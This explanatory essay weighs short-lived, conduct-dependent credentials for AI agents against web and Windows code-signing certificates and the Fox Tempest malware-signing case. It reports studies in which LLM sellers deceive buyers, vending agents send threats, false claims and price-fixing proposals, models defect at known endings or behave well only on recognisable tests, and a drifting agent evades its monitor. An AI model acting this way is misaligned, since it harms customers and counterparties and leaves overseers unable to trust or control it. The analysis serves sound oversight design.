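Sellers on eBay get 44% more negative feedback before they leave the site, according to a 2010 study by Cabral and Hortaçsu. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and describes a simulated market that tests whether AI sellers exploit such weaknesses too. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and the sellers' instructions included the number of rounds. Each seller privately chose whether to make a good product for 4 dollars or a poor one for 2, and could advertise either as good. Products advertised as good sold for 8 dollars and the rest for 3, so selling a poor product as good made a profit of 6 dollars, compared with 4 for selling a good one honestly. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and could leave a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

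Before the sellers acted, Lei and colleagues questioned them and scored the answers for plans to exploit five known weaknesses of rating systems. Every seller in all five runs planned to take advantage of the end of the market, when bad ratings no longer matter. About 63% planned to shed a bad record by coming back under a new identity, and 43% planned to exploit the opening rounds, before buyers had any ratings. Another strategy, which 23% planned to use, was to build up a record on small sales and then cheat on large ones.

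A perfect score with no variation may reflect the question as much as the sellers, and their behaviour looks different. The number of poor-quality goods was highest in the first round, at about 48, and stayed between 10 and 13 from the second round on. Some of these goods were honestly labelled, so the count is only a rough measure of cheating. The sellers' written reasoning, however, turned more to deception in later rounds.

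The market's design makes this a poor test of the last-period problem. Buyers had far more money than there were goods to buy, so everything sold, whatever the ratings. The continuation value at risk was therefore zero from the first round, and Lei and colleagues show that a seller interested only in profit would cheat in every round, with no extra cheating at the end. The GPT-4o sellers passed off poor goods as good in about 46 of 357 sales, or roughly one in eight, so something other than reputation was keeping most of them honest.

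In the second version of the market, sellers could stake 8 dollars on a claim. A buyer could challenge the claim for 1 dollar, and if the seller had lied, the seller lost the stake. If buyers challenge a fraction p of false claims, the expected profit from lying is 6 − 8p dollars, which is less than the honest profit of 4 dollars when p exceeds a quarter. This is the bond rule from the theory of last periods, with an extra gain of 2 dollars and a stake of 8 dollars, and it works equally well in the first round and the tenth.

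False sales fell to 14 out of about 462, or 3%. Sellers kept supplying good products through the final rounds, and their total profit rose by about a third. The result supports bonds as a remedy when an agent has a known last day. But the experiment compared bonds with ratings that had no effect on sales, so it can't show whether a bond works better than a credible threat to withhold future business. It also used one model and five runs per condition.

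Stakes were less effective under pressure. In some runs, Lei and colleagues told sellers that they faced a price war and let them message each other. Sellers in these runs made 8.0 false sales per run with stakes and 9.8 without, and the figure without stakes was down from 46. The payoffs had not changed, so this is another sign that a model's honesty depends on things an incentive calculation leaves out.

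### A year of vending machines

Longer simulations give an agent more to lose. In Vending-Bench Arena, made by Andon Labs, several models each run a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyses 20 of these years, in which 13 models exchanged 2,583 emails. Each agent starts with 500 dollars, pays a daily fee of 2 dollars, and aims for the highest profit. It can set prices, order stock, and email and trade with rivals. It is instructed to run the business profitably but gets no instructions about honesty or collusion.

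Li and colleagues used a language model to label each email, and checked claims about prices, stock and past actions against the simulator's records. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, a false factual claim or a proposal to fix prices. By this measure 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and about three quarters of the agents sent at least one. The results were similar when they repeated the whole procedure with language models from two other developers as the judges.

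In the simulated records, the odds of a misaligned answer were 1.65 times as high when an agent had received a misaligned email, and 1.58 times as high when it was running low on stock. If 10 in 100 answers would otherwise be misaligned, about 15 or 16 in 100 would be misaligned after a misaligned email. More capable models were no more likely to misbehave. Li and colleagues don't claim that these associations are causal.

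Their example of collusion complicates the findings about cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to a rival run by Gemini 3 Pro and proposed that they both charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3 for water to keep margins healthy. Claude Opus 4.6 earns credit for being a good partner in the prisoner's dilemma, but being a good partner to a competitor in this market means overcharging customers. Similarly, a supplier might find that an agent pays its invoices reliably, while the bicycle shops that employ the agent pay too much for parts because it has colluded with other buyers' agents.

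The simulation removes an agent only if it leaves its fees unpaid for ten days in a row, so an agent could lie to its rivals every day and keep its place for the whole year. In the incentive condition, misconduct doesn't affect p, the chance of refusal, although the agent may still lose some goodwill among its rivals.

Every run stops after 365 days, but monthly counts of bad emails wouldn't show how agents respond to the end, because agents can respond to it only if they expect it. Agents that run out of money also drop out, so the last months include only the survivors. Stock shortages, and agents treating others as they were treated, will also change the counts at any time of year. To isolate the effect of the end, researchers would have to tell some agents the closing date and keep it from others.

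### The same instructions in a different layout

The result of a last-round experiment is unreliable if a trivial change to the prompt reverses it. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs that Affonso used. Each agent's instructions described it as a strategic player out to maximise its points, either in a paragraph or in a bulleted list with the same meaning. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. Each figure comes from 30 games, and the likely range for the gap is 62 to 88 percentage points.

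Among the other models, the largest gap between any two layouts was 78 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Rewording the game moved cooperation by between 3 and 19 points, and changing how the history of play was presented moved it by at most 14. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had reported a similar gap for GPT-5.2 a few months earlier in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. The same team used essentially the same set-up both times, so this isn't independent confirmation.

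Some of the gap came from the agents reacting to each other. The change from paragraph to list moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against scripted opponents and by 75 against another copy of itself. One early defection provokes another, and two agents that retaliate can spend the rest of the game punishing each other. DeepSeek-V3.2 was instead slightly less sensitive to the change when it played against a copy of itself.

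These results weaken any comparison between models that rests on a single prompt. Affonso found a 57-point difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro in the last round, but Ye and colleagues produced a larger difference within one model by changing the punctuation and line breaks. A different layout might therefore change the ranking of the models. The same doubt applies to the two Claude models that cooperated so readily with random endings in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

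The drop at the end of a game, from 33 cooperative games to none, is harder to dismiss as a quirk of layout. Gemini 3 Pro received the same instructions in rounds nine and ten, and the main changes were the round number and one more line of history. Layout might still determine whether the drop would happen under other instructions.

This also affects what an issuer can conclude from a good record, because the operator writes the prompt. Suppose the parts agent has had a clean year, and over a weekend somebody at the software firm reformats its instructions into bullet points without meaning to change what they say. The model, key and machine stay the same. If the agent is as sensitive to such changes as GPT-5.2 was, the association is now renewing the credential of an agent whose current behavior it has never observed.

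### Tests that a model can recognise

All of the models in these experiments could probably tell that nothing real was at stake. Lei and colleagues told the sellers that the market was a simulation, and Affonso's prompt begins by telling the model that it is playing a game. The prisoner's dilemma is also one of the most written-about exercises in economics, so it was certainly in the models' training data. A model might defect more because a game harms nobody, or cooperate more because it treats the game as a test, so its choices are a doubtful guide to what it would do with a supplier's money.

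An issuer would run into the same difficulty if it tested agents before renewing their credentials. Suppose the association places 50 staged orders among the parts agent's real ones, and the agent cheats on one real order in ten. If the agent can't tell staged orders from real ones, the association has a 99.5% chance of catching it. If the agent recognises nine out of ten staged orders and behaves perfectly on those, it cheats on only one staged order in a hundred, and the chance of catching it falls to about 39%.

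More tests help, but the association would need about ten times as many to get back to its original odds, and each one gives the agent's developer or operator another example of what a staged order looks like. Training that rewards good behaviour in recognisable tests could produce this pattern without the model plotting anything. A model's conduct can follow a cue very closely. A round number was enough to switch Gemini 3 Pro from cooperating in half its games to cooperating in none.

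Complaints and unpaid invoices from real suppliers don't have this weakness, because they arise from the agent's ordinary trade. But they come more slowly than test results, and the association has to trust whoever reports them.

### Renewal that depends on conduct

None of these experiments makes renewal depend on conduct. In Affonso's games and those of Huynh and colleagues, play stops after a fixed number of rounds. In Zheng and colleagues' random games, a die roll determines when play stops. The sellers in the simulated market keep trading however many customers they deceive, and the vending agents stay in business as long as they pay their fees. The experiments show how models respond to a known or an uncertain end, but they don't test the central question about rolling probation, which is how AI models behave when renewal depends on their conduct.

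The random-ending experiment could test rolling probation with a few changes. A reviewer could replace the die, ending the game after catching a defection. Otherwise the game would continue, with a small chance of ending anyway. Researchers could set that chance so that an honest player expects the same number of rounds as in a fixed-length game. They would then compare the two games, using several layouts of the same instructions and several versions of each model.

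In half of the reviewed games, the researchers could announce partway through that reviews will stop after three more rounds. If a model cooperated under review and then behaved as Gemini 3 Pro did in round ten, renewal would only have delayed its misconduct until the announcement. A model like Claude Opus 4.6 might ignore the announcement, in which case the review would have made little difference to its behavior. The researchers would also have to vary how long evidence of a defection takes to reach the reviewer, since a model that defects three rounds before the end may be responding to that delay.

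## Deployed systems: web certificates and three-day code-signing certificates

Issuers already renew short-lived credentials automatically for websites and software, so the theory and experiments can be compared with working systems. Web certificate issuers renew a certificate without checking how its holder has behaved. Microsoft's signing service for Windows programs comes close to rolling probation, because Microsoft watches for misuse and cuts off the accounts responsible.

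### How a website renews its certificate

A website's certificate is a credential that ties the site's domain name to a public key. The issuer is called a certificate authority, and the relying party is the visitor's browser, which uses the key to confirm that it has reached the right site over an encrypted connection. If the certificate has expired, the browser normally shows a warning instead of the page.

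Site owners used to obtain and install their certificates by hand. Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues (2019) reported in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)* that this often took webmasters one to three hours in informal tests. Their protocol, ACME, automates the work through a client program that acts for the site owner and a server at the issuer.

Suppose the bicycle repair chain wants a certificate for its website. The client creates a pair of keys and opens an account with the issuer. It signs every later message with the private key, so the issuer can tell that they all come from the same account. The client then orders a certificate for the domain, and the issuer replies with a challenge, a task that only someone who controls the domain could complete, such as putting a particular file on the website or adding a particular entry to the domain name system, the internet's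 directory of names.

The client completes the task and tells the issuer, which checks for the file or the entry. If it is there, the client sends a signing request containing the public key that the website will use. The issuer signs the certificate, and the client downloads and installs it without human help.

To renew, the client orders a new certificate before the old one expires. *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, describes renewing about two thirds of the way through the lifetime as acceptable. Let's Encrypt doesn't set a new challenge every time, because it accepts an earlier proof of control for 30 days. It will cut that period to seven hours by 2028.

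### Shorter and shorter lifetimes

Let's Encrypt has issued 90-day certificates since it opened in 2015, and 90 days is still the default. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, it chose 90 days because that was short enough to push owners towards automation and long enough for those who still renewed by hand. Since January 2026, it has also offered optional certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six days. It has no plan to make these the default because not every owner has fully automated renewal, according to *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*.

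Each cut in the certificate lifetime also leaves an owner less time to notice and repair a failed renewal. The figures in the table are for a client that first tries to renew after two thirds of the lifetime has passed.

| Let's Encrypt certificate | Lifetime | First renewal attempt | Time left if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current default | 90 days | day 60 | 30 days |
| Default from 10 February 2027 | 64 days | day 43 | 21 days |
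| Default from 16 February 2028 | 45 days | day 30 | 15 days |
| Short-lived, by choice | 160 hours | hour 107 | 53 hours |

If the renewal client fails on a Friday evening, a website with a 160-hour certificate could become inaccessible by Monday morning, whereas the owner of a site with a 90-day certificate has a month to fix the problem.

The rest of the industry is also moving to shorter certificate lifetimes. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which issuers and browser makers agree rules for certificates, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime in steps from 398 days to 47, with the last step taking effect on 15 March 2029. In CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 issuers voted for the change, five abstained and none opposed it. The browser makers Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it.

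The 47-day limit does not mark a particular security threshold. DigiCert, a large issuer, explains the number as one 31-day month, half of a 30-day month and one spare day. According to the minutes of a February meeting of the CA/Browser Forum (2025), Clint Wilson of Apple, who proposed the change, similarly explained that each reduction brings the same security benefits as the one before and extends them to more certificates.

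TWCA, an issuer that abstained, accepted that shorter lifetimes reduce risk but called the final drop, from 100 days to 47, too drastic. In its statement, which the security researcher Helme reproduced, it argued that nobody could show users how much danger a 100-day certificate poses compared with the harm that phishing sites do. It also feared that some site owners who couldn't automate renewal would give up encryption.

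### Why not just revoke?

The Forum gives six reasons for shorter lifetimes, and the one that matters most for agents is that revocation works badly on the web. To check a certificate, a browser must consult a list of revoked certificates or query a separate service. A single page may load material from dozens of domains, and each connection needs a check with a service that may be slow or unreachable. DigiCert notes that browsers often ignore these services.

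Revocation can fail before the browser is involved. The Forum's rules require issuers to revoke certain certificates within 24 hours, but the Forum acknowledges that this doesn't consistently happen, even when an issuer knows exactly which certificates it must revoke. Some problem certificates are never revoked.

Expiry needs none of this cooperation, and the Forum calls validity periods and their enforcement "incredibly reliable".

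This evidence supports the assumption, in the earlier calculations for the parts agent, that an issuer may be unable to revoke a credential. But it comes from a system in which billions of browsers would each have to check for revocation. A trade association with a few hundred suppliers could more easily require them to look up a credential before shipping, and refuse to back the claims of those who don't.

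### A test of control, not conduct

The most common type of web certificate is called domain-validated. Barnes and colleagues explain that to issue one, an issuer only has to verify that the requester effectively controls the domain, not who the requester is. Frequent renewal of these certificates can therefore give the false impression that somebody regularly vets each website. Other types also cover the owner's real-world identity, but not how the owner behaves.

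Web certificate renewal is identity-only, so an online shop that takes payments and never ships anything can renew its certificate on schedule for years. The Forum's six reasons cover outdated information, issuers' own mistakes, automation, revocation and the replacement of weak cryptography, but none concerns what a site does to its visitors.

This kind of renewal does solve one last-period problem, though, which arises when a domain changes hands. Suppose the repair chain sells its domain name to a competitor. The chain still has a working certificate for the name but no longer has any business there to protect. If it can also divert some of the domain's traffic, it can impersonate the buyer. The chain will fail the next renewal challenge because it no longer controls the domain.

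How long a domain's seller can keep using a valid certificate for it depends on the certificate's lifetime and on how long issuers accept an old proof of control. Until March 2026, industry rules allowed 398 days for each. At worst, a seller who proved control just before the sale could order a last certificate 398 days later and use it for another 398, a total of 796 days. From March 2029, the limits will be ten days for the proof and 47 for the certificate, a total of 57. This total corresponds to the detection lag plus one lifetime in the theory, with the age of the proof in place of the lag.

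The issuer learns that the seller has lost control by running its own test, rather than relying on complaints. The test is quick, easy to run and hard to dispute. An issuer that wants to judge conduct has no such test, so it has to wait for evidence from other people.

A planned change will make the web's test a little weaker. Let's Encrypt and its partners are working on a challenge in which the owner adds an entry to the domain name system once and leaves it there. Owners then don't have to give their renewal software access to sensitive systems. But if someone buys the domain and copies the old entries without reading them, the seller could still have permission to obtain certificates for it.

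### When Let's Encrypt refused phishing sites

For its first few years, Let's Encrypt took conduct into account when issuing certificates. It refused domains that Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies phishing and malware sites, had flagged. A renewal under ACME is just another order, so the check amounted to a basic form of conditional renewal. Let's Encrypt dropped the check on 10 January 2019.

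Let's Encrypt's executive director doubted from the start that certificate issuers should police content. Aas (2015), in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, argued that issuers see too little content to judge it well. Google and Microsoft crawl much of the web, while an issuer can only ask them what they have found. A certificate also covers a whole domain, although the phishing may be on a single page, and content changes much faster than certificates do. A browser that recognises a phishing site can warn the visitor explicitly, while a site without a certificate only lacks the lock icon.

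Aas also pointed out that a criminal refused by one issuer can go to another, so screening is only as strict as the laxest issuer. He worried more about mistakes. As every website comes to need encryption, an issuer that wrongly refuses a certificate can take a legitimate site offline, and the slow cycle of issuing and revoking makes the error hard to correct quickly. He called this censorship even when the mistake is innocent, because the issuer would be deciding who may appear online.

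Let's Encrypt adopted the check anyway in 2015, because many people weren't comfortable with issuers abandoning the fight against phishing. When it stopped checking, Let's Encrypt explained that its certificates exist only to protect data travelling between a site and its visitors. It added that it couldn't accurately judge whether a site's content was safe, and that doing so was outside the scope of certificates.

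Critics thought issuers could do much more. Netcraft, which tracks and blocks online fraud, reported in *Let's Encrypt and Comodo issue thousands of certificates for phishing* that it had blocked phishing on more than 47,500 sites with valid certificates in the first three months of 2017. It blocked 19,700 of these sites entirely. Let's Encrypt had issued the certificates for 61% of those 19,700 and Comodo for 36%.

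According to Netcraft, the main weakness of the Safe Browsing check is that it happens too early. Software requests a certificate as soon as somebody sets up a site, before the phishing page exists, so Google has had nothing to flag. But many of the names were plainly deceptive, and an issuer sees the whole name. One began with the web address of the bank Wells Fargo and ended in an unrelated Chilean domain. The company that sold the domain would have seen only the harmless ending.

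Netcraft proposed scoring each name for deception before issuing a certificate, using a service of its own. Of the 19,700 phishing names, 49% scored above 7 out of 10, compared with 4.4% of 10,000 names drawn at random from ordinary certificates. But most applicants are honest, so refusing every name that scored above 7 could turn away many more of them than phishers. If one name in 1,000 belonged to a phisher, an issuer that did this would stop 49 of the 100 phishers in 100,000 requests and turn away about 4,400 other applicants, or roughly 90 for each phisher stopped. It could send the high scores to human reviewers instead, but a free issuer would have to find the money to review thousands of names.

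The score is also an entry check. It might stop a phisher who picks an obvious name, but a site with an innocent name would pass at every renewal, even if it were later used for fraud.

Neither side measured what the Safe Browsing check achieved. Netcraft notes that all the Let's Encrypt certificates it found on phishing sites had passed the check, but a sample of phishing sites with certificates can't include the ones that Let's Encrypt refused. The 61% share is also weak evidence of carelessness without figures for how many certificates each issuer had handed out, since free, automatic certificates appeal to honest site owners too.

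The check was probably a weak deterrent, because a phisher who is refused renewal loses little more than the price of a new domain. With 90-day certificates it was also slow. If Google flagged a site two days after its certificate began, the certificate would remain valid for another 88 days. A 160-hour certificate would remain valid for less than five, so Aas's point about slow cycles is weaker than it was in 2015. But a renewal check is still slower than the browser, which can warn visitors as soon as Google flags the site.

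### Three-day certificates for Windows software

Software publishers sign their programs so that Windows can tell who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since. Security filters often block unsigned programs, so a valid signature helps people distribute malware. Microsoft runs a signing service for publishers called Artifact Signing (formerly Trusted Signing). Once a publisher proves its identity, Microsoft keeps the private keys in its own secure hardware and signs files on request.

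Microsoft's *Trusted Signing certificate management* describes a service that issues certificates lasting 72 hours and replaces them every day. Microsoft also looks for malware that carries its customers' signatures. When it confirms a case, it can revoke the certificate and suspend the account, which stops the publisher from signing anything more. Renewals go through unless Microsoft has found a reason to stop them. Unlike the imaginary trade association, it doesn't review each publisher's record every night.

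A publisher keeps its record when its certificate changes. Every certificate carries a permanent identifier for the publisher, and Microsoft ties signing reputation to the publisher's verified identity instead of to any one certificate. Probation also needs a record that continues from one credential to the next.

A signature made with a three-day certificate can remain valid long after the certificate expires. Suppose a publisher signs a program on Monday and the certificate expires on Thursday. An independent time-stamping service adds its own signature to the file, recording that the publisher signed it on Monday. When a customer installs the program in November, Windows can verify that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, and it accepts the file unless Microsoft has revoked the certificate. Without the time stamp, the customer would get a warning.

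A certificate's expiry only stops the publisher from signing new files. A malicious file signed on Monday is still trusted in November, just as an honest one is, unless somebody revokes the certificate.

The CA/Browser Forum wants shorter certificate lifetimes because it can't rely on revocation, whereas Microsoft uses them to make revocation more precise. If a publisher had signed a year's worth of programs with one certificate, revoking it could invalidate them all. With a new certificate every day, Microsoft can revoke one day's signatures and leave the rest valid. An issuer that can punish misconduct without breaking hundreds of good programs should also be more willing to do so, and willingness to punish was the weak point in Stiglitz and Weiss's lending model.

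Microsoft's *Artifact Signing FAQ* explains that deleting an account stops certificate renewal but doesn't affect files the publisher has already signed. Renewal also stops if the publisher lets its identity check lapse, and Microsoft starts sending reminders 60 days before it expires. A dishonest publisher could ignore the reminders and sign malware on the last day. Microsoft could still revoke that day's certificate, which would hurt a company whose customers rely on the program but not someone who has already been paid for the malware.

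### The Fox Tempest case

Criminals were abusing the service by early 2025. Techzine's *Microsoft Trusted Signing misused for malware* reported that researchers had found malware signed with the service's three-day certificates, including software used to steal cryptocurrency. It also noted that companies had to show at least three years in business, while individuals could pass the identity check more easily. Microsoft responded by suspending the accounts and revoking the certificates.

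A group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest then built a business on this kind of abuse. Microsoft says the group had been selling signatures since at least May 2025. Customers uploaded malware to a website called SignSpace, and the group signed it with certificates it had obtained from Microsoft under false identities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Takes Down Fox Tempest for Providing Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool* reports that prices ranged from $5,000 to $9,500 and that customers who paid more had shorter waits.

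One customer was a ransomware group that Microsoft calls Vanilla Tempest. It bought search ads that led people looking for Microsoft Teams to a fake installer. The signed installer put a backdoor on the victim's computer, and in some cases the group then deployed ransomware.

Fox Tempest created over a thousand certificates and hundreds of accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft thinks the group very likely passed the identity checks with stolen American and Canadian identities. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* also describes invented identities and the impersonation of real organisations. As Microsoft closed accounts and revoked certificates, the group adapted by moving its customers in February 2026 onto virtual machines rented from an outside hosting company.

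Microsoft filed a civil case in New York on 5 May 2026 and obtained a court order three days later. It seized the SignSpace website, had hundreds of virtual machines shut down and, Infosecurity Magazine reports, took down about 1,000 accounts. It has revoked over a thousand of the group's certificates. Refusing renewal was one part of this response, alongside the lawsuit and the hosting company's cooperation.

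### Signed files that outlast their certificates

Microsoft's report gives the dates on which the company first and last saw two of the group's certificates. It first saw one on 18 March 2026 and last saw it on 11 May. A 72-hour certificate in use on 18 March had expired by 21 March, so Microsoft last saw it at least 51 days after it expired. For the other certificate, the gap is at least 48 days.

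The list doesn't include revocation dates, so Windows may already have been rejecting those files. But it shows how long the effects of a three-day certificate can last. Any victim who had already run the installer stayed infected, whatever happened to the signature.

Something similar applies to an agent that signs contracts. If the parts agent signs an order on the last day of its credential, the supplier may ship the goods the following week, and should be able to, because an honest order remains valid after the credential expires. The supplier's risk therefore lasts beyond the credential. The association can't remove that risk by shortening the credential's lifetime, but it could tell suppliers promptly when it has refused a renewal because of misconduct, so that they can hold back orders that haven't left the warehouse.

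### Slow evidence and fresh accounts

The fake Teams campaign gives some idea of how long Microsoft took to notice misuse. Help Net Security's *Microsoft revokes 200 certs used to sign malicious Teams installers* reported that Vanilla Tempest began signing its malware in early September 2025 and that Microsoft spotted the campaign later that month. Microsoft published its account of the revocations in October. A lag of about three weeks spans about 20 daily renewals.

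The true lag may have been longer, at over three months, since Microsoft's 2026 report dates the group's first use of Fox Tempest to as early as June 2025. Each certificate lasted only 72 hours, but this barely limited the campaign while the account behind the certificates remained in good standing.

Microsoft had been tracking Fox Tempest since September 2025, but the group's business kept running until May 2026. Microsoft could suspend an account as soon as it tied the account to the group, but by then the group could have opened others under new names. The time needed to gather evidence was therefore no longer the main obstacle once Microsoft knew about the group.

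The accounts seem to have been disposable. The rough figures, over a thousand certificates and hundreds of accounts, work out to no more than about ten certificates per account. The service makes a new certificate every day, so a typical account may have been active for days rather than months. (Microsoft may have counted only the certificates that the group used, in which case the accounts lasted longer.) If an account is used for a week and evidence of abuse takes three weeks to arrive, the owner has already abandoned the account by the time it is suspended.

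When an operator like this is refused, it loses only the price of its next identity, as in the model by Gatta and colleagues. Suppose a stolen identity that passes the check costs $500 in money and effort. Even if detection were certain, the penalty would be only $500 on a sale worth $5,000. With an 80% chance of detection, a new identity would have to cost $6,250 to make that sale unprofitable, and more if one account served several customers.

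Microsoft has responded by strengthening its identity checks, which raises this cost, but stricter checks also shut out honest people. The service offers publicly trusted certificates only to organisations in the United States, Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and to individual developers in the United States and Canada. A small software firm in Kenya therefore can't get one from Microsoft, however well it behaves.

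The group could also look for another issuer, as Aas had warned that phishers would. SecurityWeek quoted Microsoft's finding that Vanilla Tempest had used the signing services of DigiCert, GlobalSign and a third company as well as Microsoft's. Windows accepts signatures from all of these companies, so an issuer that expels a publisher fully protects its relying parties only if the other issuers learn of the expulsion.

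### Counting only the offenders who were caught

Microsoft's reports describe a group that it detected, so they don't show how many others it missed. They also leave out anyone deterred by the threat of suspension, since deterrence produces no incident to report. Perhaps thousands of publishers were tempted to sign something dubious for money but decided that their accounts were worth more. Fox Tempest, which used stolen names, is the sort of offender that conditional renewal was least likely to deter.

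The reports also do not compare three-day certificates with longer ones. To learn whether the short lifetime helped, Microsoft would have to compare the rate of misuse among its verified publishers with the rate at an issuer that has similar identity checks but one-year certificates. It would also need to count the honest publishers it suspended by mistake, because even a small error rate can cancel the benefit of frequent review, as the earlier calculations showed. Microsoft is the issuer, the investigator and the plaintiff in this case, and it has little reason to publish its own errors.

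The effect of the takedown is also hard to judge. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Microsoft saw far fewer of the group's certificates afterwards, and that a seller connected to the group complained about his difficulties and refused to sell any more to Microsoft's undercover investigators. But Microsoft also saw the group try to move its customers to a different signing service. If some of them moved, part of the drop at Microsoft would be matched by a rise at another company.

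## Designs for AI agents: leases, re-attestation and earned authority

Microsoft can suspend a publisher's account because malware with the publisher's signature eventually turns up on someone's computer. Misconduct by an AI agent may leave no such trace, so the issuer of its credential has to choose what to check. Most designs published in 2025 and 2026 check the agent's identity or its software. Few specify a response to misconduct, and nobody seems to have tested one.

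### What an issuer can check

The least demanding check covers identity and running state, as in the draft standard by Kasselman and colleagues, but a dishonest operator can pass it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also calls for time-limited credentials and re-attestation, which means repeating such a check while the agent is working.

Some designers want the issuer to check whether the agent has changed since its approval, for example through a new model, a rewritten memory or an extra tool. Rolling probation needs this check as well as a check on the agent's conduct.

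### When the agent changes during a grant

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) is about agents that change after they are authorised. It describes a coding agent that a user has authorised to find out why a test fails. During the session, the agent saves some untrusted text as a rule for later use, replaces a local testing routine with one that works over the network, and then hands the next stage to another agent that publishes releases. The user's permission stays in force throughout, although the user never assessed the system that now holds it.

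The proposed remedy is to set two limits when the user grants permission. The effect ceiling is the most the agent may ever do under that grant. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change the grant can survive. The agent's active authority can move up and down below the ceiling.

For the parts agent, the ceiling might be 900 in unpaid invoices with approved suppliers, and the active limit might start at 100. The envelope might allow new price lists but not a new language model. If the software requests a limit of 1,200, it gets at most 900. If the operator replaces the model, a monitor outside the agent's control suspends the grant before the next order, even if that order is worth only 20.

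Zhang and Zhang sort the relevant changes into six overlapping classes. The table applies them to the parts agent.

| Class | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The operator switches to a cheaper language model | Test the agent again and continue only if the envelope covers the change |
| Capability | The agent gains a tool for making bank transfers | Work out its limits again, or ask for a new grant |
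| Delegation | It passes half its orders to a second agent | Give the second agent only part of the first one's authority |
| Task or phase | It moves from comparing prices to placing orders | Grant separate authority for each stage |
| Trust context | Text from a supplier's email enters its permanent memory | Trace the source and review large orders |
| Enforcement | Somebody turns off the order log | Stop until somebody outside the agent's control restores it |

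An identity check can miss several of these. For example, the agent can move from comparing prices to placing orders without any file on the machine changing.

The monitor also can't react to a change until it receives information about it. In one of the paper's constructed examples, an agent's software loads a network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent can then run its permitted tests and send the results to an outside server any number of times, while the monitor approves every run. An association that relies on the operator to report model changes has the same weakness.

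A stricter rule would cancel the grant after any file change, but most changes are harmless, and the operator would have to keep applying for new grants. Zhang and Zhang proved what their rules guarantee but have not measured how often real agents drift or how often the rules would interrupt honest work.

### Growing on evidence

Below the ceiling, an agent's authority can shrink at any time without justification, but it can grow only if specified evidence supports the increase. A change that widens one permission while narrowing another also needs such evidence. This resembles probation, in which good results earn a larger allowance. Zhang and Zhang ask how much the evidence requirement protects against an agent that turns out to be hostile.

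Suppose the association raises the parts agent's limit by 100 after each month of prompt payment, starting from 100. A hostile operator can pay its invoices on time for eight months and reach the ceiling of 900. The evidence requirement delays the operator but does not lower the worst case, which is still a hostile operator with a limit of 900.

Now suppose the association raises the limit above 500 only after an outside auditor has inspected and signed the operator's accounts. The operator can still earn a limit of 500 by paying promptly, but nothing it does through the agent can produce the auditor's signature, so its limit can't go above 500 until the auditor signs.

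Independent evidence here has to be something the agent's own behaviour can't bring about, so a record written by somebody else isn't enough. Suppliers can truthfully report eight months of prompt payment by an operator that always meant to steal in the ninth. The agent in Gatta and colleagues' model similarly behaves well until it has enough business to steal. Zhang and Zhang list four requirements that could keep the bound low: outside attestation, a human countersignature, a calendar condition and an evaluation that the agent can't run on itself. An evaluation also has to resemble real work closely enough that the agent doesn't recognise it as a test.

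Evidence that an agent produces itself, such as test results and payment records, can still show that an honest agent is competent, so an issuer can reasonably use it to decide how much authority the agent normally gets. But it is a mistake to let this evidence remove the last limit, as some schemes for earned autonomy do at their highest stage. The guarantee from such a scheme is only as strong as the limits at its highest stage, whatever stage the agent is at today.

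The argument concerns an agent that will do anything it can, while the incentive condition concerns an operator that compares gains and losses. The ceiling helps with both. If the expected loss from stealing is about 790, a ceiling of 750 means that even an operator that earned every increase would lose by stealing, as long as it expected to stay in business. With a ceiling of 900, an operator that reached the ceiling would profit from stealing. An operator about to leave can still take up to the ceiling, so the bond needed to deter it depends on the ceiling. For a ceiling of 750 and an 80% chance of detection, the bond must be about 940.

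An agent doesn't have to give up authority it has earned, so Zhang and Zhang expect active authority to rise gradually to the ceiling and stay there. They suggest withdrawing any authority an agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. The parts agent's limit might then fall from 750 to 400 over a quiet winter. This reduces the amount at risk on an average day, but the operator can regain the higher limit by repeating the behaviour that earned it.

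Their leases expire after a set number of protected actions instead of a set time. A lease of 20 orders would bring the parts agent up for renewal several times a week in summer and perhaps once a month in winter. This ties renewal to exposure, but someone who stole an idle agent's key could use it months later. An issuer would probably want an expiry date as well, which their model allows.

### Leases charged to a budget

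*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) centers its proposal on time-limited leases. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows more when a task needs them, within limits its owner sets. Stronger permissions have shorter leases. In the paper's example, an agent may hold read permission for up to 60 minutes and write permission for up to 20.

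For every minute an agent holds a borrowed permission, the issuer deducts from a budget that refills over time. The rate is higher for more powerful permissions and for those that bring the agent closer to a forbidden combination. The main forbidden combination is having, in one session, exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something outside. Once an agent has had two of the three, the issuer charges triple the basic rate and refuses the third. Each request, even a refused one, also raises the rate for later requests, and this increase fades with time. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all the permissions the agent has borrowed.

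Parkinson and colleagues ran a short simulation to illustrate this, with figures they chose themselves. In the first case, an agent repairs a failing program. It reads the code for six minutes, borrows permission to write, and returns its read and write permissions six minutes later. This costs 93 units, against 240 for borrowing both at the start and holding them for 20 minutes.

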